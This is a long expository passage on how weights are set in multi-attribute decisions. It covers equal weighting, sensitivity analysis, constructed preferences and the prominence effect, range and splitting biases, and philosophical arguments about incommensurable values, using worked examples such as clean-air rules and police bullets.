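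Even the random weights in the table did better than the experts on average. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of them for each study, requiring only that every measure count in the right direction. They thought the skill lay in choosing the right measures, which could then simply be added together. Dawes also applied the idea to marriage, subtracting how often couples argued from how often they had sex. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with all 12 unhappy couples.

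Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the measures are uncorrelated and all have the same spread. Getting one weight wrong then costs the square of the error, as a share of all the variation in the outcome, so a weight that is off by 0.1 costs only 1 percent. If the best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, setting them all to 0.5 costs on average 1/48, or about 2 percent, per measure. (Wainer prints 1/96, because of a slip in the averaging.)

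Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had pointed out another advantage of equal weights in 1975. Outliers in a sample cannot distort them, because they are not calculated from the sample. Einhorn and Hogarth did not support equal weights when a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differed. Wainer did, because he thought equal weights lose little accuracy even when the true weights are known.

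### Why weights matter less when good things go together

If one applicant has both higher test scores and higher grades than another, any positive weights will put that applicant first. Weights can change the order of two applicants only if each is ahead on one measure. This happens in half of all pairs if scores and grades are unrelated. If they follow a bell curve, it happens in a third of pairs when their correlation is 0.5 and in 86 percent when it is −0.9.

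McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two attributes with the same spread. If the right weights are w and 1 − w, and the attributes correlate at ρ, then the correlation between the right totals and the equal-weight totals is

√[(1 + ρ) / (2 − 4(1 − ρ)w(1 − w))].

The table applies the formula to a case where one attribute should count three times as much as the other, so w is 0.75.

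| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between right totals and equal-weight totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 |

When the attributes correlate positively, someone who wrongly gives them equal weight still gets nearly the right totals. But in the last row, the equal-weight totals account for only about an eighth of the variation in the correct totals.

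### Removing the options that cannot win

McClelland accepts this mathematics but denies that it applies to most decisions. A university predicting grades wants a good prediction for every applicant, whereas a government choosing a policy only needs to find the best one, so it can discard the dominated options first. With two attributes, any remaining option that does better than another on one attribute must do worse on the other.

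For example, suppose a city scores seven possible bus routes out of 10 for speed and for how much of the city they cover.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Total with 70% on speed | Total with 30% on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

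Route 1 wins if speed has more than 60 percent of the weight, route 3 wins if it has less than 40 percent, and route 2 wins in between. An analyst might still conclude that the weights hardly matter, because over all seven routes speed and coverage correlate at 0.59 and the two columns of totals at 0.92. Those figures include routes 4 to 7, which nobody would build because route 2 dominates them. Among the first three routes, speed and coverage correlate at −0.97 and the totals at −0.85.

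The effect is weaker with more attributes, because a loss on one can be spread over several others. The average correlation among four attributes cannot fall below −0.33. McClelland found exactly that average in the case of a Massachusetts school board considering six ways to divide a fixed budget among four subjects.

To measure the effect of bad weights, McClelland imagined a continuous range of options along a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the right weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a weighted total of 0.79. Equal weights lead to (0.71, 0.71), which gives 90 percent of that total. Reversing the weights leads to (0.32, 0.95), which gives only 60 percent. But any weight between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second attribute gives at least 95 percent. When the trade-off is more severe, so that a gain on one attribute means an almost equal loss on the other,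 equal weights can reduce the total by as much as 47 percent.

The original view is still partly right, because on these figures rough weights are usually good enough as long as their order is right. McClelland suggests ranking the attributes and using the ranks as weights, so that with three attributes the most important gets 3, the next 2 and the last 1.

### A police bullet and a model car

Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from the same case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping someone from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets for stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers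 could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet that scored highest was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

For Dawes, this shows how far one can get by choosing the right attributes and adding them up. McClelland reworked the case with two attributes, stopping effectiveness and avoidance of severe injury, which correlated at −0.98. Dawes counts eight undominated bullets, but McClelland finds that only three can win, whatever linear weights are used. On scales from 0 to 1, they score (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The first wins if stopping effectiveness has less than 33 percent of the weight, and the third wins if it has more than 54 percent. Equal weights select the second, and they worked in Denver as a compromise. But somebody who put 55 percent on stopping effectiveness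 would have chosen the most damaging of the three, so the policymakers' disagreement mattered.

Newman found that equal weights could also change the choice of a car. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on eleven attributes, with weights from 20 for fuel economy down to 3 for a small turning circle. Cars with better fuel economy tended to have slower acceleration, more noise and less protection in a crash. The club's weights put the Volvo 164E first, with 68 points out of a possible 88. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, by 87 points to the Volvo's 86. Under the club's weights the BMW had only 59 points and tied for eighth, so anyone who shared the club's values but used equal weights would have chosen a car that scored 13 percent lower than the Volvo. Using the attributes' ranks as weights put the Volvo first again.

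*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* describes a test on 70 people, who had a financial incentive to take it seriously. The methods of finding weights gave systematically different results, yet on average they predicted people's preferences about equally well, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the trade-offs they imply depend on the scales. If the government scores the clean-air rules from worst to best on each attribute and weights all three attributes equally, B gets 67.6, N 66.7 and A 33.3. These weights imply values of $9 million for an avoided death and $450,000 for a job, even if a minister chose them to avoid putting a price on life. Adding rule C to the list would raise the implied value of an avoided death to $36 million.

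### Testing many weights at once

An analyst can also test whether the weights matter in a particular case. The simplest test changes one weight at a time until the recommendation changes, but this can miss small changes to several weights that together reverse the choice. In *Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions*, Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida describe methods that look for the smallest combined change that would let another option tie with the top-ranked one.

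In the clean-air case, the weights on worst-to-best scores were 0.476 for deaths, 0.429 for cost and 0.095 for jobs. The smallest change that brings A level with B shifts the weights to 0.567, 0.387 and 0.046. Bringing N level with B requires a change about one and a half times as large, to 0.340, 0.509 and 0.151. By this measure, A is B's closest rival, even though A ranks last at the original weights.

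*Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models* (1997) proposes varying all the weights at once by simulation. The analyst draws many sets of weights at random and counts how often each option wins. According to Nishizaki and colleagues, the analyst can draw from all possible sets, draw only from those that keep the attributes in a given order of importance, or imitate the errors people make when stating their weights.

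If only the value of an avoided death, *v*, is uncertain, no simulation is needed. Suppose *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere from $5 million to $20 million. N is best below $5.75 million, which covers $0.75 million of the $15 million range, or 5 percent. B is best from there to $14.5 million, or 58 percent of the range, and A is best in the remaining 37 percent. Other ways of drawing the weights give very different shares.

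| How the analyst draws the weights | N wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million to $20 million per death avoided, spread evenly | 5% | 58% | 37% |
| 5 to 20 deaths avoided per $100 million, spread evenly | 17% | 70% | 13% |
| Any weights on the three worst-to-best scores | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Only weights that put deaths above cost and cost above jobs | 0% | 45% | 55% |

The 58 percent is the proportion of a range chosen by the analyst in which B has the highest total, not the probability that B is the right choice. If the range ran up to $30 million, B's share would fall to 35 percent and A's would rise to 62 percent, without any new evidence about the value of a life.

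The first two rows cover the same range, since $5 million per death is 20 deaths per $100 million. Spreading deaths per $100 million evenly, instead of dollars per death, puts more of the draws at low values of *v* and cuts A's share from 37 percent to 13 percent. People who say they have no idea what the weight is, and so treat all values as equally likely, still have to decide which quantity to spread evenly.

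In the third row, N wins most often because it is best on two of the three attributes. An official who wanted to help A could raise its share by splitting deaths into several attributes, such as deaths of children and deaths of adults. In the fourth row, which leaves out sets of weights that count cost or jobs for more than deaths, N never wins.

Counting wins leaves out how much an option wins or loses by, as in Zeleny's example of the three bets. B's total averages $270 million over the range in the first row, compared with $150 million for A and zero for N, even though A comes first in the count for the fourth row.

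A share is easiest to use when it is close to 0 or 100 percent. If everyone involved agrees that, over these ranges, deaths matter more than cost and cost matters more than jobs, they can drop N and argue about A and B.

Hyde (2006), in *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, complains that many tests vary only the weights, and recommends varying the forecasts at the same time. At $10 million per death avoided, A would overtake B if it avoided more than 127 deaths instead of the forecast 100. A forecast error of that size would change the choice, just as raising *v* to 14.5 would.

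### Eighty-five coal sites

In *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power*, Abdussami, Daley and colleagues (2026) ranked 85 retired American coal plants as sites for fusion power. Five fusion experts rated the importance of 21 criteria from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights. Federal incentives received the largest weight, about 17 percent. These weights are averages, and the experts disagreed widely. Among the five criteria about location and connections, one expert's ratings gave transport 14 percent of the weight and another's gave it 60 percent. The experts also rated each criterion's importance in general, which is the mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent.

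The Somerset plant in New York ranked first with a score of 0.637, just ahead of Dunkirk, also in New York, with 0.634. The lowest-ranked site scored 0.319. The researchers calculated the smallest change in each weight that would make any two sites swap places. It was 0.07 percent for the landslide hazard weight and nearly 26 percent for the fault line weight.

The first figure, the smallest weight change that reorders any pair, is so small because 85 sites make 3,570 pairs, and some of them are almost level. For example, the sites in 55th and 56th place both score 0.480. A swap between those two would not matter to a company looking for one site. Such a company would want to know how far a weight must move before Somerset loses first place, which the first figure does not show.

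The weights on the four main groups of criteria clearly matter, because a different site ranks first in each group. The G G Allen plant in North Carolina ranks first on state policies but 65th on hazards. Somerset ranks 14th on state policies, 11th on federal policies, 5th on hazards and 31st on location and connections.

Abdussami and colleagues also checked their list for three coal sites that fusion companies have chosen or are studying, or that lie near a chosen site. The three rank 33rd, 60th and 64th. The companies may weight the 21 criteria differently, or they may care about something the criteria omit, such as whether a local utility wants to work with them. In the second case, adding the missing criterion would improve the list more than adjusting the weights.

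## The view that the question creates the weights

Swing weighting, wage studies and surveys of willingness to pay all assume that people already have trade-off rates that an analyst can measure. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Amos Tversky came to doubt this. Most people know whether they prefer tea to coffee, but few have decided how many jobs they would give up to avoid a death. When an analyst asks, people work out an answer on the spot, and the form of the question influences it.

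In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the idea. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on hard or unfamiliar choices supports the third umpire.

Experiments can test this idea because standard utility theory rules it out. If someone has a fixed ranking, two logically equivalent ways of asking about it should produce the same order, which theorists call *procedure invariance*. Weighing objects works this way, since a pan balance and a sliding scale both show the same stone to be heavier.

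### Two road-safety programs

The best-known test is in Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). Participants read that about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents in Israel, and that the transport ministry was considering two programs.

| Program | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million | 67% |
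| Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% |

X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, so the two programs are equally good if a life is worth about $614,000. Two thirds of the people who chose between them picked X, which is the better choice for anyone who values a life at more than that.

Other groups saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing, and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X would be valuing 70 lives at an extra $28 million, or $400,000 each, and so should choose Y when X costs $55 million. Only 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for X.

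Different people answered the two kinds of question, so the experiment did not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But the gap between 67 and 4 percent is much too large to result from chance differences between the groups.

Tversky and his colleagues proposed that the more prominent attribute, here the number of deaths, weighs more when people choose than when they match. This is now known as the *prominence effect*. People who have to choose look for a reason they can defend, and "it saves more lives" is a good one that requires no arithmetic. Filling in a blank also requires them to say how much the extra lives are worth.

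Another possible cause is anchoring, starting from a number on the page and adjusting it too little. A person filling in the cost of X might start from Y's $12 million and stop too soon, which would imply a low dollar value per life. But anchoring has the opposite effect when the blank is a number of deaths. Someone who starts from Y's 570 deaths and writes 540 for X is accepting an extra $43 million to save 30 lives, or $1.4 million each, which favors X. Since hardly any answers favored X, anchoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

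Later researchers disagreed about which feature of the task matters. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favored the option that was better on the main attribute more when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave cash values. Rating scales fell in between. The paper attributes this to a difference between qualitative and quantitative thinking. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes instead that the main attribute gets more weight whenever the goal is to tell options apart, and less when the goal is to make them equal.

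### Bets, prices and cleaner air

Slovic and Lichtenstein had already found a similar reversal among gamblers. In an experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, players considered pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average.

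Players chose the two bets about equally often. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent did this.

A player with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose the player values the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 9, but would rather have the safer bet. The experimenter sells the player the long shot for 15 chips, exchanges it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 9. The player has now lost 6 chips and has no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this could happen to players who stuck to their answers.

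The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results in 1979. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed an experiment to deal with them, but the reversals persisted.

According to Slovic, the main cause of the reversals is that people overprice bets that offer a large prize at poor odds. When they have to answer in money, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. They fell from 41 percent to 24 percent when experimenters offered prizes such as movie passes and restaurant dinners.

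Another experiment asked people to choose between better air quality and a better computer, and to give a cash value for each. Forty-one percent of participants chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. An agency surveying these participants would rank the computer first if it asked what they would pay, but clean air first if it held a vote. Cost-benefit analysts who survey the public about the environment usually ask for a price.

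### Breaking a tie

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose at random between options they have judged equally attractive, in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. Participants imagined that their job was to evaluate medical projects. They first filled in a number that would make two projects equally attractive, such as how many men one would have to treat to match another that treated 100 women. Later they chose between the projects they had matched, with the advice to pick at random if they were indifferent.

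In Sweden, 940 people recruited on two university campuses gave usable answers to the matching questions, and 150 of them also made the choices at least a month later. In the United States, 435 people did both in one online session.

| Answer | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Matched men and women as equally valuable | 88% | 95% |
| Of these, chose the project for women | 84% | 82% |
| Matched their compatriots and foreigners as equally valuable | 76% | 81% |
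| Of these, chose the project for compatriots | 94% | 90% |

Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people want to give answers they can justify. Treating men and women as equal is the easiest answer to defend when the question allows it. A forced choice rules that answer out, so people look for the next best justification. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

The order of the projects might have contributed to the Swedish result, because the women's project always came first. When Swedish participants had to choose between two identical projects, 61 percent took the first. The American study randomized the order and still found a strong preference for women. However, while 79 percent of Swedes chose to treat patients who would otherwise certainly die over patients with some chance of surviving untreated, only 46 percent of Americans did.

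Such experiments cannot measure how strong the hidden preference is. Someone who would save 100 women rather than 100 men, but 101 men rather than 100 women, would reasonably write "100" and then choose the women. The road-safety experiment is better evidence that weights change, because the values people gave when matching did not make X and Y equally good.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, ran a similar test with health and money. In one scenario, a cancer treatment cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1 percent of patients immediately. Participants stated the cost at which a treatment without these deaths would be equally good. Someone who answered 1.2 million was willing to pay an extra 200,000 kronor per patient to remove a 1 percent risk of death, which is 20 million kronor per death avoided.

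When the same people later chose between the treatments at the prices they had set, 90 percent of respondents from the Swedish public and 81 percent of an international group of experts on setting priorities in health care took the safer one. In a second scenario, about a risk of paralysis, the figures were 94 and 86 percent. A health service that always paid for the safer treatment at such prices would have less to spend on other patients.

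The cancer figure for the public comes from 660 of the 1,217 people in the survey. Persson and colleagues excluded everyone who refused to put a higher price on the safer treatment. They think most of these people were protesting against the question. The study measured how common the effect was but not how large, and to measure its size they suggest raising the price of the safer treatment until people switch.

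### Ranges that people overlook

People often neglect ranges, as Parnell and Trainor's students did. Psychologists have repeatedly asked people to weight the same attributes over wide and narrow ranges, and most people adjust the weights too little. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found this with both methods they tried. On their index, where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, the average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

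The form of the question makes a large difference. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. So swing weighting greatly reduces the problem it is meant to solve, but doesn't remove it.

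Monat's example of three cars shows the effect that the remaining error can have. The buyer says that price deserves 70 percent of the weight and gives 10 percent each to fuel economy, performance and style, but the prices are nearly the same.

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style | Total, no adjustment | Total, index 0.62 | Total, full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
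| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

(Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord's first total, but the weights and scores give 3.0.)

With full adjustment, the weight on price falls to about 18 percent and the Accord wins easily. With no adjustment, the Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper. The middle column uses Monat's weights for an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, and the Cavalier still wins narrowly. Monat chose the numbers to produce a failure, and admits that poor adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged.

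The clean-air case is also vulnerable. The minister gave 100 points to avoiding 100 deaths and 90 points to saving $900 million. When the expensive rule C is added to the list, the cost swing becomes $3,600 million and should get 360 points. If the minister raises the score only to 200, A ranks above B. The ranking changes at about 220 points, so a minister who makes less than about half of the necessary adjustment chooses the wrong rule.

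These results could be evidence that people do have stable values. They may hold a settled attitude, such as "lives matter more than money," and repeat it whatever the range. Monat takes roughly this view, and recommends keeping people's ratings of importance but scoring options on wide scales based on the best and worst they can imagine. But somebody would still have to choose the ends of those scales, and that choice would determine the trade-off rates.

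### Splitting an attribute in two

Weights can also depend on how finely the analyst divides objectives into attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) presented people with three objectives, described by a list of three, four, five or six attributes. An objective got more total weight when the list described it in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though less with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

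One explanation is that detail attracts attention. Another is that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* turns this second explanation into a mathematical model. Suppose a minister's considered weights are 0.476 for deaths, 0.429 for cost and 0.095 for jobs, but the minister moves only halfway from equal weights toward them. With three attributes, the resulting weights imply a value of $9.6 million per death avoided. If the analyst splits deaths into deaths of children and deaths of adults, the two together start with half of the weight instead of a third, and the implied value rises to $12.9 million.

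Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that group averages do not show what individuals do. If some people give an attribute a very high weight and others a very low one, their average can look like the answer of someone who weights all attributes about equally. A later experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. This result suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another.

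Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's warning about weights based only on rank applies to McClelland's shortcut. For the clean-air rules, ranks of 3, 2 and 1 give deaths half of the weight, and B wins by 0.60 to A's 0.50. If the analyst splits deaths into children's and adults' deaths, and both rank above cost, the ranks become 4, 3, 2 and 1. Deaths then have 70 percent of the weight, and A wins by 0.70 to 0.52, assuming the share of avoided deaths that are children's is the same under both rules.

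### One at a time or side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied how judgments change when people see an option alone instead of next to another. In one experiment, people considered two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. A torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another number to compare it with.

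The same problem arises with numbers of lives. Erlandsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Hsee and others in which people paid less attention to how many victims a project would help when they judged the project alone. An official who reviews only the mild clean-air rule learns that it would avoid 40 deaths, but may have little sense of whether that is a good result. An official who sees A next to it knows that A would avoid 60 more.

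Comparing options can also mislead. The buyer will take home only one dictionary, and may notice a torn cover every day but never notice missing entries. This argument is weaker for the clean-air rules, because 60 deaths matter whether or not anybody compares them with something else.

### What background does to the price of a life

Even the value of avoiding a death, the most studied weight in public policy, depends on what people read before they answer. Johnson and Finkel, in *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, asked members of the public which regulations they would accept for the whole country. Some respondents said how much the nation should spend to prolong a given number of lives, while others said how many lives would have to be prolonged to justify a given cost.

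In a study of 356 people, Johnson and Finkel tested three kinds of background information. They compared the costs and benefits with higher and lower real figures, restated large numbers in smaller, more familiar terms (a cost of $1 billion is about $3 per American), and described costs as either widely spread or concentrated. When they combined all three, the average value of prolonging one life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8 million.

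In the clean-air case, that would change the recommendation from doing nothing to B. How researchers treat extreme answers can matter just as much. In Johnson and Finkel's earlier survey, the average was $31 million with every answer included and $5.5 million without the top and bottom 5 percent. The recommendation is A with the first average and doing nothing with the second.

Some of the background was surely useful, because a person who learns what $1 billion means per head understands the question better. The higher average may therefore be the better one. But the researchers chose which comparisons to show, and others might have produced a different average.

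Some of the variation has causes other than people constructing values. In the earlier survey, a quarter of those who started from a number of lives gave answers that implied a life was worth $100 or less, or $1 billion or more, compared with 2.5 percent of those who started from a cost. When Johnson and Finkel later asked another 402 people about such answers, common explanations included inattention, strong opinions about regulation and trouble turning a value into a number. Some of these people may have had a trade-off rate and failed to express it.

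Rheinberger, Schläpfer and Lobsiger (2016), in *A Novel Approach to Estimating the Demand Value of Road Safety*, found similar effects in Switzerland, although they gave respondents realistic costs based on each person's taxes and driving. Respondents who considered a smaller set of safety programs were willing to pay 38 percent less than those who considered a larger one. Telling people which parties supported or opposed the programs cut average willingness to pay by about 20 percent. That effect came from supporters of right-wing parties, which had voted against expanding road safety in Parliament.

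Rheinberger and colleagues point out that such influences need not be irrational. A voter who knows little about road safety can learn something from the range of programs on offer or from the position of a trusted party. A minister who uses the resulting figure should still know that it would have been different if voters had been offered a different range of programs.

### Asking in several ways

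Decision analysts reply that if people build their trade-offs during the interview, the analyst should help them build good ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves agreed. With Robin Gregory, they recommended multi-attribute utility analysis for valuing the environment, and wrote that its designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects."

Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, describe one such process. The decision maker first learns how the questions work by practicing on unrelated problems, using values the analyst supplies. They then construct judgments about the real decision and reconcile any that conflict.

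Suppose a woman chooses road-safety program X but says that X would be only as good as Y if it cost $40 million. The analyst tells her that her first answer implies a value of more than $614,000 per life and her second a value of $400,000. She could make her answers consistent by raising the $40 million figure to $60 million, if she decides that she had underestimated what 70 lives are worth, or by switching to Y, if she decides that "it saves more lives" was too quick a reason.

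There is evidence that people can learn to be consistent. In the 1990s, two teams of economists eliminated the reversals between choosing bets and pricing them by letting people trade repeatedly, showing them the results and penalizing inconsistency heavily. Earlier trading experiments had not eliminated the reversals. A minister choosing a site for nuclear waste gets no comparable feedback, because the minister decides only once and loses no money for answering inconsistently.

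Experience alone seems to help only a little. Persson and colleagues found that experts who had called two treatments equal then chose the safer one 84 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the public. Experts who had worked on setting health-care priorities did about the same as experts overall.

Eliciting weights by several methods is most useful when the methods have different faults. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, explicit trade-offs reflected attribute ranges but gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weights or direct ratings did. An analyst who used both trade-offs and swing weights would notice the disagreement and could investigate it. But methods can also share a fault. Weber and colleagues found the splitting effect with several techniques, so agreement among those techniques would not show that the analyst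 had divided the attributes sensibly.

Testing whether reconciled weights are right is harder than testing whether they agree. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* describes an experiment in which 200 people weighted attributes of the American nuclear waste sites by four methods. Success was measured partly by agreement within each method and between methods. A person's weights could agree perfectly in both ways and still have been different if the analyst had started with another question. Models that correct for splitting have a related problem because they assume that a person has underlying preferences to recover, and Slovic denies that people always do.

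An analyst can sometimes leave the disagreement unresolved, because B is the best clean-air rule over a wide range of values. But if swing weighting values an avoided death at $13 million and matching values it at $16 million, the recommendation depends on the method, and the minister should know that before choosing.

Helping people construct their values also gives the helper power over the result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean pointed out that doctors may shape a patient's preferences while trying to respect them. He argued that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for it. An analyst who wanted A could ask the minister to choose between two rules, knowing that choices favor the one that saves more lives, while an analyst who wanted B could ask for a match.

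The psychologist David Krantz went further and concluded that people "do and should act as problem solvers, not maximizers." He thought they may have many goals with no common measure, and no quantity to maximize. In that case, training the minister and reconciling every answer would make the weights consistent but wouldn't give the minister a good reason to follow them.

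## The view that some goods cannot share a scale

Krantz suspected that people's goals have no common measure. Many moral philosophers agree, but they base this view more on the nature of the goods than on how people answer questions. If they are right, a minister who cannot say how many jobs a life is worth may be unable to because there is no such number.

### Three claims under one name

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for several claims, three of which matter for policy: that two goods have no common unit of measurement, that nobody can compare them at all, and that nobody should ever trade one for the other.

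The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, though the diagonal is obviously longer. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that values can also be compared without a common unit. We have no unit for both justice and mercy, but punishing crimes in proportion does more for a state's legitimacy than a parking officer mercifully letting one driver off. Chang thinks cost-benefit analysis is at best a crude guide when values lack a common unit. Officials could still judge that avoiding 100 deaths is worth spoiling one view.

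Two goods are *incomparable* if neither is better than the other, they are not equally good, and no other relation of comparative value holds between them. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* started much of the modern debate, also calls this "incommensurability". Many philosophers think that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options, so incomparability would threaten any justification for choosing between such goods, not just one based on a weighted sum.

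A ban on trading one good for another is a separate view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one good is worth more than any amount of another. Trumping is incompatible with incomparability, because anyone who always ranks lives above money has compared them.

### Friends, money and clean air

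Raz asks how people would respond to an offer of a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most would refuse and feel insulted. Raz takes this to show that they believe companionship and money cannot be compared. If they believed companionship was worth more, he argues, they should be glad to buy some. He also holds that only people who believe the two cannot be compared are capable of companionship, so someone who puts a price on friends cannot have real friends, even though they make no mistake about value.

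Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, doubts that being a friend requires believing that friendship and money cannot be compared. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar is surely still capable of friendship. It would also be strange if a person's first answer to the question of whether the two are comparable settled whether they had ever had a friend.

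Raz observes, more usefully for policy, that people who would never take cash to end a friendship will move far away for a better-paid job, even if the friendship suffers. Chang gives similar examples about safety. Most people would refuse a lump sum to breathe a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. A clean-air rule is more like the job than the lump sum, because the government is dividing its efforts among many things that people need, not selling anyone's life. Raz's argument about friends therefore gives a minister little reason to refuse to compare A with B.

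Elizabeth Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that cost-benefit analysts who value human life and the environment only as commodities miss the proper roles of both in public life. Anderson also thinks that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if making it serves no practical purpose. For example, someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what they owe their mother and their friend, without working out which relationship has more value.

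Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare. Ranking all the world's paintings is pointless, but a curator with room for one more has to choose between two. A minister choosing between two clean-air rules is in the same position. Anderson's approach would still lead the minister to ask different questions. These might include what the government owes to people who have to breathe the air and what it owes to workers whose jobs depend on polluting it, and the minister can't answer either with a price per death avoided.

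### A small improvement that settles nothing

The small-improvement argument, as Chang (2002) calls it in *The Possibility of Parity*, is the best-known argument that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equal to it. It needs no special claims about friendship or life. Applied to the clean-air rules, it has four steps.

1. After studying all the evidence, the minister judges that neither A nor B is better than the other.
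2. An engineer finds a way to run B for $199 million instead of $200 million. The cheaper version, B+, is better than B.
3. The minister still does not think that B+ is better than A. The choice involves 60 deaths, 1,700 jobs and about $700 million, and one more million does not settle it.
4. If A and B had been equally good, anything better than B would also have been better than A. B+ is better than B but not better than A, so A and B were not equal.

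A minister who valued an avoided death at exactly $14.5 million would reject the third step. At that value A and B tie, and saving a million dollars breaks the tie in favor of B+. The argument depends on the judgment that no such exact figure is correct.

Chang describes cases where ignorance seems unlikely, in reply to the objection that there may be a correct figure the minister doesn't know. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. Chang also describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a winner.

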